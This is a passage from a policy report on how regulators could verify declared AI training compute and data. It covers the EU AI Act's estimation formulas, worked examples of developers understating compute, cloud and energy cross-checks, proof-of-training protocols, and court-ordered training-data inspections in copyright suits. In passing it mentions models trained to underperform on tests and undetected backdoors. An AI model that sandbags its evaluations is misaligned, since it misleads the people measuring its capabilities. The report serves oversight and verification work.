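The guidelines let a provider choose one of two formulas, but Erben and colleagues would require both so that the regulator can compare the results. They looked at 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, using a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some inputs.

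These are differences between methods, in a small sample of developers that chose to be open. They show how far apart honest estimates can be, but not how often developers falsify their estimates.

The study proposes comparing the threshold with the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. (Its annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which is slightly lower.) If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. This is a reasonable way to settle an honest disagreement, but if the higher estimate is true and the lower one is false, the result will be too low.

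The study says that a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates, or a mismatch with other information from the provider, would be evidence of non-compliance. Some very large false reports would pass this test. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reports its hardware-based estimate accurately, because its cloud provider could contradict a lower figure. It then understates its training tokens, so that the architecture-based estimate comes to 3.1 × 10^24. The gap is just under tenfold, and the geometric mean is about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The model would escape classification even though its training compute was three times the threshold.

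Erben and colleagues recommend a closer look at smaller but significant gaps, without giving a number for them. A regulator could derive one from the Commission's 30% margin. If two estimates of the same total are both within the margin, the higher can be at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.9, times the lower. If the gap is larger, at least one estimate must be outside the margin, so the regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation. Some honest developers would have to answer questions, but explaining a calculation takes very little work compared with training a model.

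Limiting the gap between the two estimates, however tightly, will not catch a developer that falsifies both consistently, and the usual way of measuring utilisation makes this easy. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the tokens per second that the run processed, divided by the maximum that the chips could have processed with that model. Calculating that maximum requires the amount of arithmetic per token, which is about 6 · P. A developer that measures U this way has therefore already used P and D in the hardware-based formula, so the two estimates will agree whatever number of tokens it reports.

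Suppose the invented run processed 8 trillion tokens at 58% utilisation, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer reports 5.5 trillion tokens and 40%. Its two estimates match, the cloud invoice is genuine, and 40% is an ordinary utilisation. Utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60%, so a developer can understate its compute in this way by up to a factor of three without reporting anything unusual. If it also controls the records of chips and hours, it can understate the total by much more.

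The study acknowledges that comparing a developer's own figures with each other can't detect fraudulent reporting. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Without that access, they can compare the figures with evidence from other sources.

### Checks against outside evidence

Cloud providers hold the best outside evidence because they already collect data for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues explain that a provider can often recognise a large training run from the hardware alone. A customer that holds tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for a month or more is probably training a large model. The provider can then estimate the compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours used and an assumed utilisation. Data on traffic between the chips allows a more precise estimate,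 though Erben and colleagues describe both estimates as upper bounds.

The invoice for the invented run shows 5.76 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. At utilisations of 20% to 60%, they would have performed between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the invoice can't show whether the run exceeded the threshold.

Invoices can show that a smaller training run stayed below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. H100s working in 16-bit need at least 2.8 million chip-hours to perform that much computation, even at full peak speed. If a developer's invoices show 2 million chip-hours, its training compute was below the threshold whatever the utilisation, as long as it trained in 16-bit and used no other chips. Except for those two conditions, a developer well below the threshold can therefore prove its claim with records it didn't write.

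This check has several weaknesses. A developer can split its training between cloud providers, so each invoice covers only part of it. Some developers and cloud providers have close business ties or belong to the same company, so the invoice is hardly independent. The study reports that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the AI Act doesn't clearly authorise the Commission to demand data from cloud providers. It suggests a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have good reason to agree, but a developer with something to hide could decline.

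Energy use provides another estimate of how long the chips ran. If each H100 draws about 700 watts, the 8,000 chips use around 4 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. A regulator could estimate chip-hours from an electricity bill, given data for the right building and weeks. It would still need to know the utilisation to convert chip-hours to FLOP, so the bill wouldn't resolve the dispute over whether utilisation was 40% or 50%.

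The source of the energy figure also matters, because the Act accepts estimates. A figure the provider calculated from its chip-hours will agree with them, so only a metered figure is worth comparing. A common EU method for measuring energy looks unlikely soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed energy reporting among the matters to set aside for the year.

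A regulator can also look for evidence of training compute in the model's performance. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute increase, and that this error helps predict its scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues propose working backwards from the scores to estimate the compute. The method requires no confidential records, so a regulator could use it for spot checks on models whose declared compute is well below the threshold.

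Estimates of training compute based on test scores are rough, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. One study describes a small model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% more compute. A regulator who estimated compute from the second score would greatly overestimate it. Developers can also train or prompt a model to do badly on a test, which would make the estimate too low. A surprisingly high score is a good reason to ask for the job logs, but it would be weak evidence on its own in a dispute over a fine.

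The cross-checks examine different parts of the calculation:

| Evidence | What it helps check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's other estimate | Arithmetic and large inconsistencies | Figures that the developer falsified consistently |
| Cloud provider's data | Chips and hours, which give an upper bound | Utilisation, number format, chips rented elsewhere |
| Metered electricity | Approximate chip-hours | Utilisation, other work at the same site |
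| Test scores | Whether the declared total is plausible | Efficient methods, deliberate underperformance |

### Reinforcement learning and continuous training

Both formulas work best for one long run in which a model reads a fixed body of text. A growing share of training doesn't fit this description. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the compute can go into writing the answers, and 6 · P · D doesn't include that compute.

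For example, suppose the model with 250 billion weights generates 3 trillion tokens of answers and the developer trains it on the best third. Generating the answers takes 2 · P FLOP per token, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Training on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 · P FLOP per token, also 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. A developer that counted only the training would report half of the true amount. Generation can also take a much larger share of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, according to the study.

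The guidelines' general rule seems to include the compute used to write the answers, since that compute contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are less clear about the program that scores the answers. If that program is a separate model, its training doesn't count, but the annex doesn't mention the compute it uses while scoring. Scoring can take a lot of compute if the scoring model is large and reads every answer.

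The hardware-based formula counts all the work done on a given set of chips, including generating the answers as well as training, but also work that the rules exclude, such as evaluations. Erben and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation figure doesn't distinguish between one model training in 16-bit and another generating text in 8-bit at the same time. They suggest using the peak speed for the smallest number format in such cases, which may overestimate the total. A developer could avoid the problem by using separate chips for each kind of work, but that might slow down its training.

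Reinforcement learning used to be such a small part of training that these questions hardly mattered. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its main training run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, they put all the training after the main run at about 20% of the total. They also say that developers of reasoning models other than DeepSeek had not published details of how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell what share is normal.

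Continuous training makes it hard to say when a run ends. A developer may update a released model every month, and each update adds to the total. If the invented model started at 8.25 × 10^24 FLOP and each monthly update added 3 × 10^23, it would pass the 10^25 threshold with the sixth update, although that update would be no larger than the others. In such cases, the study suggests that a developer notify the Commission when it commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

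To keep the total correct, a developer would need to record the compute used to produce each checkpoint and which earlier checkpoint it came from. These records also matter for the exclusion of failed experiments. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a side run and records it as a failure. The compute doesn't count if the developer discarded the weights, but it does if the developer started the final model from them or merged them into it. Invoices and electricity bills are the same in both cases, so the regulator would need evidence of how the developer produced the final weights.

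## Can records prove that a training run produced a given model?

For small models, records can largely prove that a training run produced a given model. Researchers have exposed many kinds of false training transcript, partly by retraining short stretches between checkpoints, but a small amount of undeclared data can still go undetected. There seems to be no published case of an outsider checking a run anywhere near 10^25 FLOP.

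### What a proof has to achieve

Choi and colleagues call the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer declares which data produced its finished model. With high probability, the verifier must accept a true transcript and reject a false one, whatever feasible method the developer used to forge it. They assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it, so a test can deter lies without catching every one.

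The obvious test is to repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The verifier therefore has to check samples instead. Sampling will almost certainly miss a transcript that misreports only a few pieces of text. Choi and colleagues accept this limit and concentrate on detecting larger lies.

A good protocol meets two conditions, faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect invented checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. Uniqueness means that it is practically impossible for a developer to find a second, innocent dataset that would lead to the same final weights. A developer with such a dataset could declare it in place of the one actually used, and every part of the training that the verifier reran would match.

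### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of checking a model against its checkpoints, but for other uses. They wanted to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a company that distributes training across many computers check the work those computers do.

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and can have it timestamped. The verifier retrains the stretches in which the weights moved furthest. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a forger who skipped some of the work is likely to have left a large jump. Later researchers forged records that passed such checks,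 so the guarantees are weaker than Jia and colleagues claimed.

Even a sound proof-of-learning would not be enough for a regulator, because it is meant to stop only forgers who use less computation than the original training took. That suits cases of theft, since a thief wants to avoid the expense of training a model. But a developer hiding a dataset from a regulator may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than it used to train the model.

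Jia and colleagues also require a check on a run's starting weights. Without one, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have begun from a lucky random start. A developer that starts from an existing model must therefore supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start. A regulator could use the same rule to check whether a developer built its final model on a supposedly failed side run.

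### Retraining a segment

A transcript divides a run into segments, each lasting from one checkpoint to the next. To check a segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order with the declared settings, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. On ordinary systems the two differ slightly even if the developer is honest, so Choi and colleagues use a formula from the proof-of-learning literature to measure the gap:

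error = |R − B| ÷ ½(|R − A| + |B − A|)

A is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, B is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and R is the verifier's own result. The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The formula divides the gap between B and R by the average distance that the two trainings moved from A, because a gap that is trivial when the weights move a long way could be serious when they hardly move.

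For example, if the developer's training moved the weights by 10.0 and the verifier's moved them by 10.2, a gap of 0.3 between the two results is an error of about 0.03, and a gap of 6 is an error of about 0.6. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept the segment in the first case and reject it in the second.

To repeat a segment of training accurately, the verifier needs a checkpoint that includes both the weights and the running averages of recent updates that most training programs keep. These averages affect the size of the next update.

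Retraining a segment takes as much compute as training it did, so the verifier can retrain only a few. If a developer falsified one segment out of 18 and the verifier retrains two at random, it has a one-in-nine chance of picking the false one. If the developer falsified nine, the chance of picking at least one is about 76%. Choi and colleagues therefore test every segment with methods that need less compute, and retrain mainly those that look suspicious. One such method is to plot how far the weights moved in each segment and look for outliers.

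### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

A model usually predicts text that it has just trained on a little better than similar text that it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage is largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text and then fades. They score it as follows:

memorisation of a text = average prediction error on held-out texts − prediction error on that text

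The verifier scores each declared text by subtracting the model's error on it from the model's average error on held-out texts, which the developer kept out of training. The verifier calculates this score at the checkpoints before and after the segment and takes the difference. For example, if the average error on held-out texts is 3.20 before the segment and the error on a declared text is 3.21, the text's score is −0.01. If the two errors are 3.19 and 3.09 afterwards, the score is 0.10, a rise of 0.11. Most texts in a true segment show a rise. The rise is missing if the developer made up the checkpoint or trained on something else.

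A verifier can use the same scores to detect a developer that declared more data than it used. The verifier finds the level below which 10% of the changes among held-out texts fall, then counts how many declared texts have changes below it. If the model trained on all the declared texts, very few will. If the developer skipped half of them, the skipped texts will behave like held-out ones, so 10% of the skipped texts, or 5% of all declared texts, will fall below the level. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 50%, an estimate of the largest share the developer could have skipped.

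These tests need no training, and a verifier can run them on 1% of the texts. But they work only on texts the verifier has, so they test correctness and not completeness.

### Fixing the order of the data

There are two known ways to build a second transcript that survives retraining. A developer can choose "random" starting weights that happen to lie close to the finished model. Or it can construct or reorder examples so that each update pushes the weights towards the finished model. Choi and colleagues try to prevent both by taking away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. A program derives both from a seed number, which the developer must calculate from the data:

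seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data, and r is a random number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same dataset. To construct an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction at step 9,000, the developer would have to know the weights at that step. But adding the example to the dataset changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. The weights at step 9,000 would be different, so the example would no longer push them in the chosen direction.

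The verifier recalculates the seed using only the hashes of the data and checks that it gives the declared starting weights. The verifier then tests whether training followed the data order that the seed produces, by checking whether texts from a segment show a larger rise in memorisation than the median text in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half of them will, and the chance that at least 70 out of a sample of 100 will is about 1 in 25,000.

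A developer could try one value of r after another until an innocent dataset led to the right weights, but Choi and colleagues argue that this would take impossibly long. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file of weights but not how the model behaves. A large model has an astronomical number of these equivalents, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument is informal and assumes that the equivalents lie far apart, which isn't true of every model, and Choi and colleagues call their protocol as a whole "not provably robust".

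The developer also needs to have all the data before training starts, or at least receive it in large batches, each with its own seed. This rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data as it trains, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. For a reasoning model, the protocol could at best cover the main run.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and they simulated several kinds of fraud on it. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of models whose developer, EleutherAI, released the exact order of the training data.

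| Fraud | How it works | Result on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Join the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Hide the jump by inserting averages of two real checkpoints | Caught by the memorisation test, using 1% of the data |
| Skipping data | Train on less than the declared data (5%, 50% or 95% less) | The memorisation test flagged even the 5% case, for retraining to confirm |
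| Adding data | Train on undeclared data as well, in one segment (50% more web text, or 5% more in the form of computer code) | Missed by the memorisation test, but visible as a jump in the weights and caught by retraining |

The new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. This figure assumes that the verifier samples 1% of the data and that measuring a model's error on a text takes a third as much computation as training on it. It excludes retraining, which adds another 5.6% for each of the run's 18 segments that the verifier chooses to retrain.

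The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models, which is encouraging for using the tests on much bigger ones. In the model with 70 million weights, the effect had faded by the end of training and the test for skipped data didn't work well, but in the model with 1 billion weights, the effect was still clear at the last checkpoints.

Adding undeclared data is the fraud that matters most to regulators, and the tests are worst at detecting it. The verifier can't test for a text it doesn't know about, so it has to retrain a segment that contains the added data. If the developer added data throughout the run, almost any segment will do. Retraining would therefore help detect the compute fraud described earlier, in which a developer trains on 8 trillion tokens and reports 5.5 trillion. If the developer spread the extra 2.5 trillion evenly, every segment would contain about 45% more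 data than declared, close to the 50% that retraining caught in GPT-2.

A developer could probably add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments without detection. The developer can also skip an equal amount of declared data in the same segment, which suppresses the jump in the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address small additions and can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

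A GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the smallest addition in the experiment was about 25 million tokens, or some 200 long novels at 120,000 tokens each. One such novel would have filled only a quarter of one of the 18,000 batches, so an author won't be able to use this method to find out whether a developer used her book.

A developer could also make small direct changes to the weights, or report false settings that disguise how far the weights should have moved. Choi and colleagues list both among the attacks their protocol might miss.

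### Why honest results differ

Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

AI chips split long sums between thousands of units that work in parallel. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that different types of chip split the work differently, and that delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order in which they are added. A different order changes the result only slightly, but every update builds on the last, so the differences grow. When the researchers trained the same models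 on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, data order and seed, the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

A verifier's tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for this variation. Jia and colleagues say the right tolerance depends on the chips, the model, the data and the time between checkpoints. They suggest using the average size of a few updates as a rule of thumb, or having a law set the tolerance. Choi and colleagues instead run the same segment several times and see how far apart the results are, which seems better because it measures the variation in the run being checked.

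If the tolerance is too tight, the verifier will accuse honest developers, and if it is too loose, a developer can hide changes inside it. Even the best tolerance leaves some room for hidden changes, because a verifier who retrains the model can't distinguish a small fraud from the ordinary variation between chips.

### Making results match exactly

If both sides could get identical weights, the tolerance could be zero. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on small models. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Some remain because a value can lie very close to a rounding boundary. If two chips round to whole numbers and one gets 2.4999 while the other gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the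 auditor rounds them the same way.

With this log, the three types of chip produced identical weights, both when training an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2. The auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. A dishonest developer could steer the result by choosing rounding directions, but only among very similar models, all trained on the declared data.

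Identical weights also have identical hashes, which makes disputes much easier to settle. Srivastava and colleagues use an "optimistic" procedure, in which everyone presumes the training was honest until an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the whole run and compares hashes with the developer. If the final hashes differ, the two compare the hashes halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the segment where their results first differ. A judge with modest computing power can then rerun that segment to see who is right.

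This would suit a court or a small regulator, but someone would have to pay for the second training run. The method also made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the developer, and Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once to future work. Zero-knowledge proofs could spare the auditor the second run, but *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checks that need less computation, describes cryptographic proofs as still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

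### Larger models

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, September 2026) describes what appears to be the largest training run that outsiders can replay exactly. The team trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month. They work for Gensyn, a company that sells training on networks of other people's computers and so has a commercial interest in verification.

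Gensyn's software makes every type of chip do arithmetic in the same order and round the same way, instead of logging rounding decisions. It also puts the data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of chips. Donaghy and colleagues released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can therefore download a checkpoint, replay a step on a single computer and check that the result matches the published hash exactly.

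Exact matching catches frauds that a tolerance would let through. One undeclared sentence in a batch would almost certainly change the weights and therefore the hash. But somebody has to replay that step to detect the change, and the run has 80,957 steps. At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and well over two years for the whole run. They want many volunteers to check a few steps each, but they don't report how many steps outsiders have checked so far. The company had to restart its run several times, and it confirmed that each restart was exact by comparing the hashes of the steps it repeated.

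The software was about five times slower than standard training software on the same chips, or nearly seven times slower with the hashing that the real run used. Few companies would accept that slowdown for a large commercial model. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, so an auditor who replays a step has to trust Gensyn's code to some extent.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking to the developer's side. A program runs alongside training and, at every update, records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data. It signs the record and replays a random 1% of the updates. The verifier then checks the record, which takes far less computing than retraining. With the program running, training took at most 1.19 times as long for a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, but they tested fraud detection on a model with only 100 million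 weights.

Researchers who tested the memorisation method of Choi and colleagues found it poor at detecting added data, as its inventors had said. The researchers' own method was reliable if the additions were spread across the run. Additions concentrated in fewer updates are harder to catch. A program that replays 1% of updates has about a 10% chance of replaying at least one falsified update if there are 10, 63% if there are 100 and 99% if there are 500.

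The bigger problem is that the program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed. They built a leaderboard of academic models, where that assumption may be reasonable. It is harder to justify for a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and a large fine at stake.

Frontier developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training software that gives bit-for-bit identical results each time, with little loss of speed. The company wanted this for debugging, since engineers can find the cause of a fault more easily if they can reproduce it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a larger loss at another project, where fixing the order of addition slowed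 matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, by about 20%.

DeepSeek's result is encouraging for verification, but it shows only that the company can repeat its own work. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a run can repeat perfectly on one type of chip and still give different results on another. An outside verifier would need the same chips and software, or a way to imitate them. *Hawkeye* (2026) is a step toward imitating them. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for choosing which parts of a fine-tuning run to replay, *Hawkeye* exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor.

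OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6 · P · D formula, roughly 2,600 times less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody knows yet how well the tests would work on a run that used thousands of chips, lost some along the way and ended with months of reinforcement learning.

Access to the developer's materials and chips may be a bigger obstacle to finding out than computing power. The invented run on 8,000 chips took 5.76 million chip-hours, so retraining 1% of it would take 57,600 chip-hours, or 80 chips for 30 days, which a well-funded regulator could rent. The data, code and checkpoints would be harder to get because the developer regards them as trade secrets. If the developer designs its own chips, the regulator might not be able to get the same ones at all. For that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a segment and have the developer retrain it on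 its own chips, saving checkpoints much more often. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints and repeat the request until the segment was small enough for the verifier to check itself.

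## What has court-ordered inspection of training data shown?

American copyright lawsuits have given outsiders their closest look so far at the data used to train large commercial models. Lawyers and experts have found millions of newspaper articles in OpenAI's training data, and internal records have shown that Anthropic and Meta downloaded books from pirate libraries. Inspectors have depended heavily on the developer, which supplies both the data and the machine for searching it.

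Copyright holders who sue an AI developer can get access to its training data through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence. The data is relevant because the copyright holders have to show that the developer copied their works. To protect the developer's secrets, the judge issues a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it.

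### Inside the inspection room

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Several other news organisations also sued, and together they call themselves the News Plaintiffs. Groups of authors sued separately. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, a judicial panel combined twelve lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in New York in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most of the disputes over evidence.

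OpenAI first agreed to show its training data to authors who had sued it in California. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room with a computer isolated from the internet and all other networks. A later agreement in New York, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), sets detailed rules for such a room, but covers only the data that Microsoft used to train OpenAI's models after their main training.

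| Subject | Rule in the Microsoft protocol |
|---|---|
| People | Inspectors sign a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft gets their names five business days before their first visit, and they show photo identification and sign a log each day |
| Machine | Microsoft provides a secured laptop with search tools. Inspectors can ask for other software seven days ahead, and Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse |
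| Searches | Inspectors visit during business hours, but their programs can run around the clock for several days |
| Notes | Inspectors can write down file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but can't copy the data itself |
| Copies | Inspectors ask for limited extracts. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object, and the court settles any dispute |
| Monitoring | Microsoft can watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying |

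The rule on notes lets an expert testify that 412 of a newspaper's articles appear in a certain file without taking any of the articles out of the building. This testimony is nearly as good as a copy for supporting a claim that the data includes certain works.

The protocol does much less to show that the data is complete. Microsoft decides what to put on the laptop, and the plaintiffs can ask for other data that someone has "disclosed or discovered", so they would have to learn about a missing dataset from an email, a witness or some other source before they could ask for it. Courts can also order a developer to hand over a dataset instead of just showing it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court did this on condition that the parties first updated their security plan.

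### Lost results and disputed searches

OpenAI gave the News Plaintiffs access to several hundred terabytes of text. In a joint letter to the court in November 2024, the News Plaintiffs reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching and found millions of the plaintiffs' works, but that the system had failed nearly a dozen times in the first week. OpenAI replied that badly written searches had overloaded the system. The News Plaintiffs formally asked OpenAI to admit which of their works it had trained on. OpenAI objected that these requests covered almost 20 million works and amounted to nearly 500 million separate questions.

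On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the News Plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set aside for the inspection. The plaintiffs' lawyers reported the loss to the court in a letter, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, and said they had no reason to believe it was intentional. OpenAI disputed their account. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024), the two sides argued over whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or reformatted it in a way that let the plaintiffs run their searches again.

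The plaintiffs lost work, but the training data survived. A verifier that stores its findings on the developer's machine can lose them through an ordinary mistake by the developer's staff. Microsoft's protocol, which the parties signed four months later, lets inspectors take away a copy of their notes at the end of each day.

A more serious dispute concerns what OpenAI could have found by itself. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had already searched for their content several times, partly in an internal project called Giraffe. They say they could confirm this only in April 2026, when a company witness testified for the second time. Wang had ordered the second session because the witness was badly prepared for the first. The public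 version of the motion redacts much of his testimony. In August, OpenAI answered that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and built their motion on routine practices in large lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Whoever is right, a regulator could avoid this problem by asking for the developer's own past searches and analyses along with the data. If a developer says its records are too large to search, the verifier should test that like any other factual claim.

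### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI built two datasets, Books1 and Books2, from books it downloaded from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large online pirate library. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that it removed both datasets in July 2022, that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on LibGen books, and that none of its current models were trained on them. Legal Reader quotes Wang's observation that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has deleted.

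The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. OpenAI first said that it no longer used them, and later that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the advice secret. She rejected the authors' separate argument that the advice had furthered a crime or fraud, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

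OpenAI appealed to Stein. At a January hearing, he said "it's not a good look" that the company had wavered, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But in February he reversed Wang's order. MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that OpenAI had never disclosed the protected advice, so it hadn't given up the privilege.

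The ruling means the best evidence of why OpenAI deleted the data may stay secret, but it doesn't prevent the authors from proving that the datasets existed or showing what OpenAI did with them. The deletion also makes it harder to check OpenAI's statement that no later model used the books, because an inspector can't compare later datasets with the deleted text. If OpenAI had kept a list of the files and their hashes, an inspector could at least search its later datasets for exact copies. A list of titles would help the inspector find altered copies.

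### Keeping and producing ChatGPT's logs

The parties have fought even harder over ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' conversations. The logs can show whether ChatGPT reproduces articles, though they aren't training records. The dispute also illustrates how a company's routine data deletion affects evidence.

In May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. In October, the parties agreed to end this duty for new logs (Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

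The News Plaintiffs originally asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then argued that it should search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the plaintiffs' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant material. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

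According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. It delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made the data unusable. In January, it supplied a version with fewer redactions.

Replacing 1.7 million of the 20 million conversations in a sample can distort the result when only a few hundred of them matter. If the replacements are just like the originals, the plaintiffs lose very little. But if the missing conversations were more likely to contain news articles, as the plaintiffs believe, the sample will understate how often ChatGPT reproduced them. To try to measure this kind of bias, the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* to draw random samples of logs and test whether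 two sets differed materially. Regulators could use the same method whenever a developer has lost part of a record but some data of the same type survives.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. These older logs matter because the filter may have kept much of what the model had memorised out of later ones. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, and postponed a decision on sanctions.

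### Where the data came from

In two California cases, internal records established quite firmly where the data came from. In one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs learned that one of Anthropic's founders had downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen in 2021, and that the company had downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

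Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Scanning books it had purchased was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on how it had obtained each copy, which nobody could have learned from the model. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The parties used the pirate libraries' catalogues and copyright registrations to identify the works eligible for payment.

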